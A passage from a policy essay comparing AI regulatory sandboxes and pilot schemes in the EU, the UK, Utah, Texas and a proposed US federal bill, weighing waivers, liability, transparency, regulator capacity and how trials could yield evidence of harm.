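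The agency switches off the AI after ten months. The offices then work without it until the agency has published the results and its decision, whatever they are. This period also shows whether the offices can still manage without the AI. If both stages succeed, the agency extends the AI to the remaining offices but keeps ten without it for another two years, in case staff elsewhere slowly lose the ability to spot a wrong refusal.

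## What do current laws on AI sandboxes and pilots allow?

The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) distinguishes advisory sandboxes from regulatory ones, and an AI sandbox may be either. In an advisory sandbox, officials only explain how existing rules apply to a new product. In a regulatory sandbox, the state temporarily changes or suspends a rule so that companies can try something the rule forbids.

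An advisory sandbox can help a company comply with the law, but it can't show what would happen if the law were different. A trial that waives a legal requirement can show this if it has a comparison group.

### The European Union: supervision with few waivers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or share one with other countries. Under the amended *Article 58*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, any developer that meets "transparent and fair" criteria may enter. Authorities must answer applications within three months, and small firms can normally take part for free. The developer and the authority agree on a plan to test the system for a limited time before it goes on the market.

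The AI Act suspends very few of its own requirements. Article 57 mainly protects developers from fines for breaking the Act, provided they follow their sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. They are still liable for any damage they do to others, and the authority can stop a test if a serious risk cannot be reduced. Article 59 contains a more substantial exception, which lets developers reuse personal data collected for another purpose to build certain systems in the public interest, for example in health or transport. They may not use the data to make decisions about the people concerned.

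Afterwards the authority writes an *exit report* on what the company did, what happened and what they learned. The bodies that later assess the product must take the report "positively into account". It becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, so a company can keep an embarrassing result private. National authorities must also publish yearly reports, or summaries of them, that cover incidents and lessons and may recommend changes to the Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that rules like these make the whole Act an "experimental infrastructure", but concedes that much of it is not yet operating.

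### Testing on real people

Article 60 lets developers test *high-risk* systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. These are systems for uses such as lending, hiring and public benefits, where the Act is strictest. The developer sends a plan to the authority and may usually begin if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. The developer must report serious incidents, and it must be possible to reverse or ignore the system's decisions.

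Article 61 requires each person's informed consent. The developer has to explain the purpose and length of the test, the right to refuse, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. People can leave at any time without giving a reason. The police may test without consent only if asking for it would prevent the test and the test has no negative effect on the people involved.

These protections limit what a test can find. The benefits agency in the earlier illustration included every claimant who didn't opt out. A developer testing the same system under Article 60 would need each claimant's agreement first, and those who agreed might have simpler claims or more confidence in computers than those who refused. The time limit also matters, because a six-month test would have only a 15% chance of exposing the slow loss of skill in the earlier example.

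Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends Article 60 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests in vehicles and aircraft. It copies most of Article 60's conditions but leaves out the one about reversing decisions. The omission is understandable, because nobody can reverse a car's failure to brake, but the other safeguards have to be stronger in a field where mistakes can kill.

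### One working sandbox

*Article 57* originally required every country's sandbox to be running by 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect six days before that deadline and postponed it to 2 August 2027.

Most countries would have missed the original deadline. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites a count from August 2025, when only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were building one, four intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. Spain still had the only working sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). It has hosted 12 high-risk systems.

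The same amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This is better than the old schedule, under which companies would have had to comply with many of those requirements on the day the sandboxes were due, but it still leaves little time. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and takes three months to answer its first applicant, a lender would enter it one month before having to comply. Protection from fines is of little use to a company before then, because most of the requirements don't yet apply to it.

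The detailed common rules are late too. The European Commission consulted on a draft of them until 30 December 2025, and the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), commented on it in March. On 1 April, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reported that the Commission had not yet adopted the rules. Countries that started early therefore had to design their sandboxes without common rules.

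The amendment also allows the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, to open a sandbox for the whole EU. It would cover systems whose developer also built the underlying model, with exceptions for some uses, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Small firms would have priority, but few have built a general-purpose model. A start-up that builds an AI tutor on another company's model would generally have to use a national sandbox.

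On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on common principles for sandboxes. It would be non-binding. Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, says it is meant for areas that EU legislation doesn't yet cover, so it would not replace the AI Act's rules. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. It could do that if national trials showed which rules were unnecessary, but it couldn't require countries to run those trials.

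### Britain: advice now, waivers later

In October 2025 the British government proposed going much further, with an AI Growth Lab that would exempt chosen companies from particular rules for a limited time. According to the call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), each company would need a licence setting out its safeguards, and the Lab could end a pilot at any time. After a successful pilot, ministers could make the change permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament scrutinises less closely than a full act.

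DSIT intends to set "red lines" that no pilot could change, including consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. Yet its main medical example is a pilot of AI that reads scans without a radiologist. To protect patients, British law requires a registered professional to take responsibility for each X-ray or CT scan and its interpretation. DSIT could keep the limits on radiation and change only who interprets the image, but that would still modify a safety rule. The list of red lines needs to be far more precise to make clear which rules it protects.

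DSIT also says that people's rights to compensation would not change. Luke Scanlon, a fintech specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, has asked for more clarity about liability if something goes wrong. In the radiology example, if no professional is responsible for reading a scan, a patient with a missed tumour might have the same right to sue as before but not know whether to sue the hospital or the software company.

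South Korea requires companies in its information technology sandbox, which opened in 2019, to buy liability insurance. If a trial injures someone, the company has to show that it was not at fault. Insurance is especially useful when a start-up couldn't pay for the damage itself.

The version of the Growth Lab that has opened is advisory. The UK government launched it in June 2026 with legal services as the first sector, and applications opened on 3 August. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, says the lab requires no changes to existing rules. According to the government's *AI Growth Lab* notice, participants get no funding, official approval or *safe harbour* (protection from enforcement).

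In Britain, waivers need an act of Parliament. The government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the 2026 King's Speech, and Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, promised legislation in the autumn. In September her successor, John Healey, was still promising powers to help businesses test technologies "from delivery robots to medical treatments" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). Britain's plans are therefore a good example of how a waiver scheme might work, but there are no results yet.

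### Utah, Texas and a federal bill

Utah already grants waivers under a 2024 law. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates a separate agreement with each company. An agreement can limit the number of users, reduce fines, or suspend a state requirement, as Doctronic's did for prescription renewals. Banta (2026), in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, describes an office that lets companies test AI under customised oversight while it studies which rules the state might need. The office reports to legislators every year and can recommend new laws.

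Texas has had a broader scheme since January 2026, when its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect. A company can test a system for up to three years without a state licence it would normally need. During that time, the attorney general and state agencies may not punish it for breaking a rule they have waived. They can't waive the act's central prohibitions, such as those on AI designed to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully.

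In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would extend the idea to federal regulations. A company would apply for a waiver to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would pass the request to the agency responsible for the rule. If the agency didn't answer in time, the office would assume the agency had no objection. Each waiver would last two years, and companies could renew it for up to ten years in total. The bill is not law. The CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets, also contains provisions for federal AI sandboxes.

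| Scheme | Who may enter | What it relaxes | Liability for harm | What participants or officials report | How a trial ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | Any developer that meets the criteria | Fines, and some limits on reusing data | Unchanged | Exit report, and yearly reports by authorities | On the date in the plan, unless the authority extends or stops it |
| UK waivers (planned) | Approved businesses | Named rules outside the red lines | Rights to redress unchanged | Results of monitoring, followed by an evaluation | Time limit, then possibly a permanent change |
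| Utah | Companies that negotiate an agreement | State rules and penalties named in the agreement | Depends partly on the agreement | Harmful incidents, and a yearly report to legislators | After one year, or two with an extension |
| Texas | Approved applicants | Licences and other state rules | State can't punish conduct it has waived | Performance and risks every quarter, and a yearly report to legislators | After three years, or later for good cause |
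| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Approved applicants | Federal agencies' rules | Consumers could still sue | Harmful incidents within 72 hours, and reports to Congress | After two years, or up to ten with renewals |

*Utah's and Texas's terms are those of the laws that created the schemes.*

### Are sandboxes deregulation?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* that the bill creates "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that civil rights, labour and consumer groups have asked the Senate to remove the sandbox provisions from the CLARITY Act.

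Supporters answer that a waiver is temporary, covers only named rules and comes with closer supervision than other companies get. CIPL (2025), a think tank that companies help to fund, describes a good sandbox as "collaborative compliance", in which the regulator and the company work out together how to meet the law. That description fits the European sandboxes and the British advisory lab, which leave nearly all rules in place, but it is a weak defence of the SANDBOX Act. After ten years without a rule, a company will have built its staffing and software around not having to follow it, so restoring the rule would be expensive. The bill's critics are right that such a waiver could become permanent in practice without anyone deciding it should.

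Whether a shorter waiver is reasonable depends on the rule. Some rules forbid a use of AI only because their drafters assumed that a person would do the work. The government can reasonably test whether such a rule still protects anyone by suspending it for a year for a few hundred people and having someone check the results. It can't learn this from an advisory sandbox, because the forbidden use never takes place there.

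#### Help for small firms

Citing a 2023 OECD report, DSIT expects companies in the Growth Lab to attract 6.6 times as much investment as they would without it, and says that sandboxes can bring products to market 40% sooner. In the British financial sandbox, Cornelli and colleagues found that investment rose by only about 15% compared with firms that entered later. The two investment figures may not measure quite the same thing. But much of the gap probably arises because regulators admit promising firms that would have raised more money anyway, so the smaller figure is a better guide to a sandbox's effect.

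It also supports the complaint that sandboxes favour chosen firms, since rivals the regulator turns away miss the same advantage. Open criteria and free entry, as in the EU, reduce this problem. Utah's individually negotiated agreements make it worse, although they let the state fit the safeguards to the product. A regulator could publish each waiver and offer the same terms to any company that accepts the same safeguards.

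Waivers may not address what holds most companies back. The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* agrees that the Lab would make AI easier to adopt, but says the largest obstacles are a lack of skills and usable data. DSIT cites a survey in which 60% of businesses called regulation a barrier, which is consistent with the Society's view because regulation can be a barrier without being the largest one.

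#### Regulators without enough staff

The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that some countries will give their sandboxes more resources than others, and that companies might choose the less strict ones. Ahern (2025), a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, also fears that national differences will lead to inconsistent interpretations of the AI Act.

The Act gives participation in any country's sandbox the same legal effect across the EU, which increases the temptation for companies to choose the weakest one. In an invented example, 26 sandboxes each detect 80% of faulty products and one detects 30%. If companies spread themselves evenly, the sandboxes detect 78% overall. If every company with a doubtful product goes to the weakest sandbox, that sandbox detects only 30%. Mutual recognition still helps honest small firms, which would otherwise have to repeat the process in several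 countries. An exit report doesn't replace the later assessment of the product, so other authorities have a second chance to find the fault. With so few sandboxes running, there is no evidence yet that companies shop around.

Lack of staff is most dangerous where applications are approved automatically if the agency doesn't respond in time. Under the SANDBOX Act, if an agency received thirty applications and could review only ten by the deadline, the other twenty would be approved unread. Article 60's 30-day limit creates a similar risk in Europe, but a test that nobody has reviewed must still meet the conditions on consent and reversibility.

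#### What the public gets to see

The critics' complaint about secrecy applies most strongly to the EU's exit reports. Elsewhere the record is mixed. Britain's medical regulator published long reports on both completed rounds of its AI Airlock, including unflattering results, and Utah published its agreement with Doctronic and a review of the early months. Neither example shows that an agency will publish results when a trial goes badly wrong. A legal duty to publish would be more reliable than leaving publication to individual agencies.

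### Evidence of harm

Most of these schemes require companies to report incidents or risks, which helps with harms that people notice. But none of the laws or proposals requires a comparison group, so the hidden bias in mortgage models described earlier could go unreported in any of these sandboxes.

The EU has made that kind of harm easier to find. Article 4a, added by the July amendment, lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. The conditions are strict, and developers must delete the data afterwards. A national authority could combine this permission with a sandbox plan that requires tests on matched applications, so that the plan provides evidence about harm as well as help with compliance.

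The planned British powers come closest to linking a trial to a decision. The UK government says it would make a change permanent only where evidence shows it is "safe and effective". But it hasn't said how safe a change must be, what it would be compared with, or who would evaluate it. The department running the Lab will be under pressure to show economic growth, so it should set the standard before the first company enters and leave the evaluation to someone else.

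CybeRights (2026), a policy note on the European schemes, argues that sandboxes will fulfil their promise only if authorities deliberately design them for learning. The laws allow authorities to write a comparison group, an independent evaluation and a stopping rule into a sandbox plan or a licence, but do not require any of them.

### From one sector to another

None of these schemes makes entry to one sector depend on results in another. In that respect they are almost the opposite of Acemoglu and Lensman's "regulatory sandbox", which keeps AI out of the more harmful sectors until people know more. The AI Act bans a few uses and sets conditions for others, but otherwise leaves every sector open from the start. The waiver schemes waive restrictions in older laws for one company or one subject at a time.

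European law indirectly links results in one sector to rules in another. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, and it must consider whether similar systems have already caused harm and how easily people can reverse the outcome. Problems in a hiring sandbox could therefore lead to stricter rules for a related use elsewhere. A good result in hiring would not open any other sector to AI, because no other sector's permission to use it depends on results in hiring.

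Britain could link trials in different sectors more directly, since each sandbox would need its own secondary legislation. DSIT plans to choose subjects by their strategic value, potential for growth and regulatory barriers. Legal services went first in the advisory lab partly because of strong demand from industry. Neither choice is based on what could be learned in one sector for use in others. But if a trial of AI in planning offices showed that staff stopped checking its advice, ministers could refuse to start one in radiology until hospitals had shown how they would prevent the same problem.
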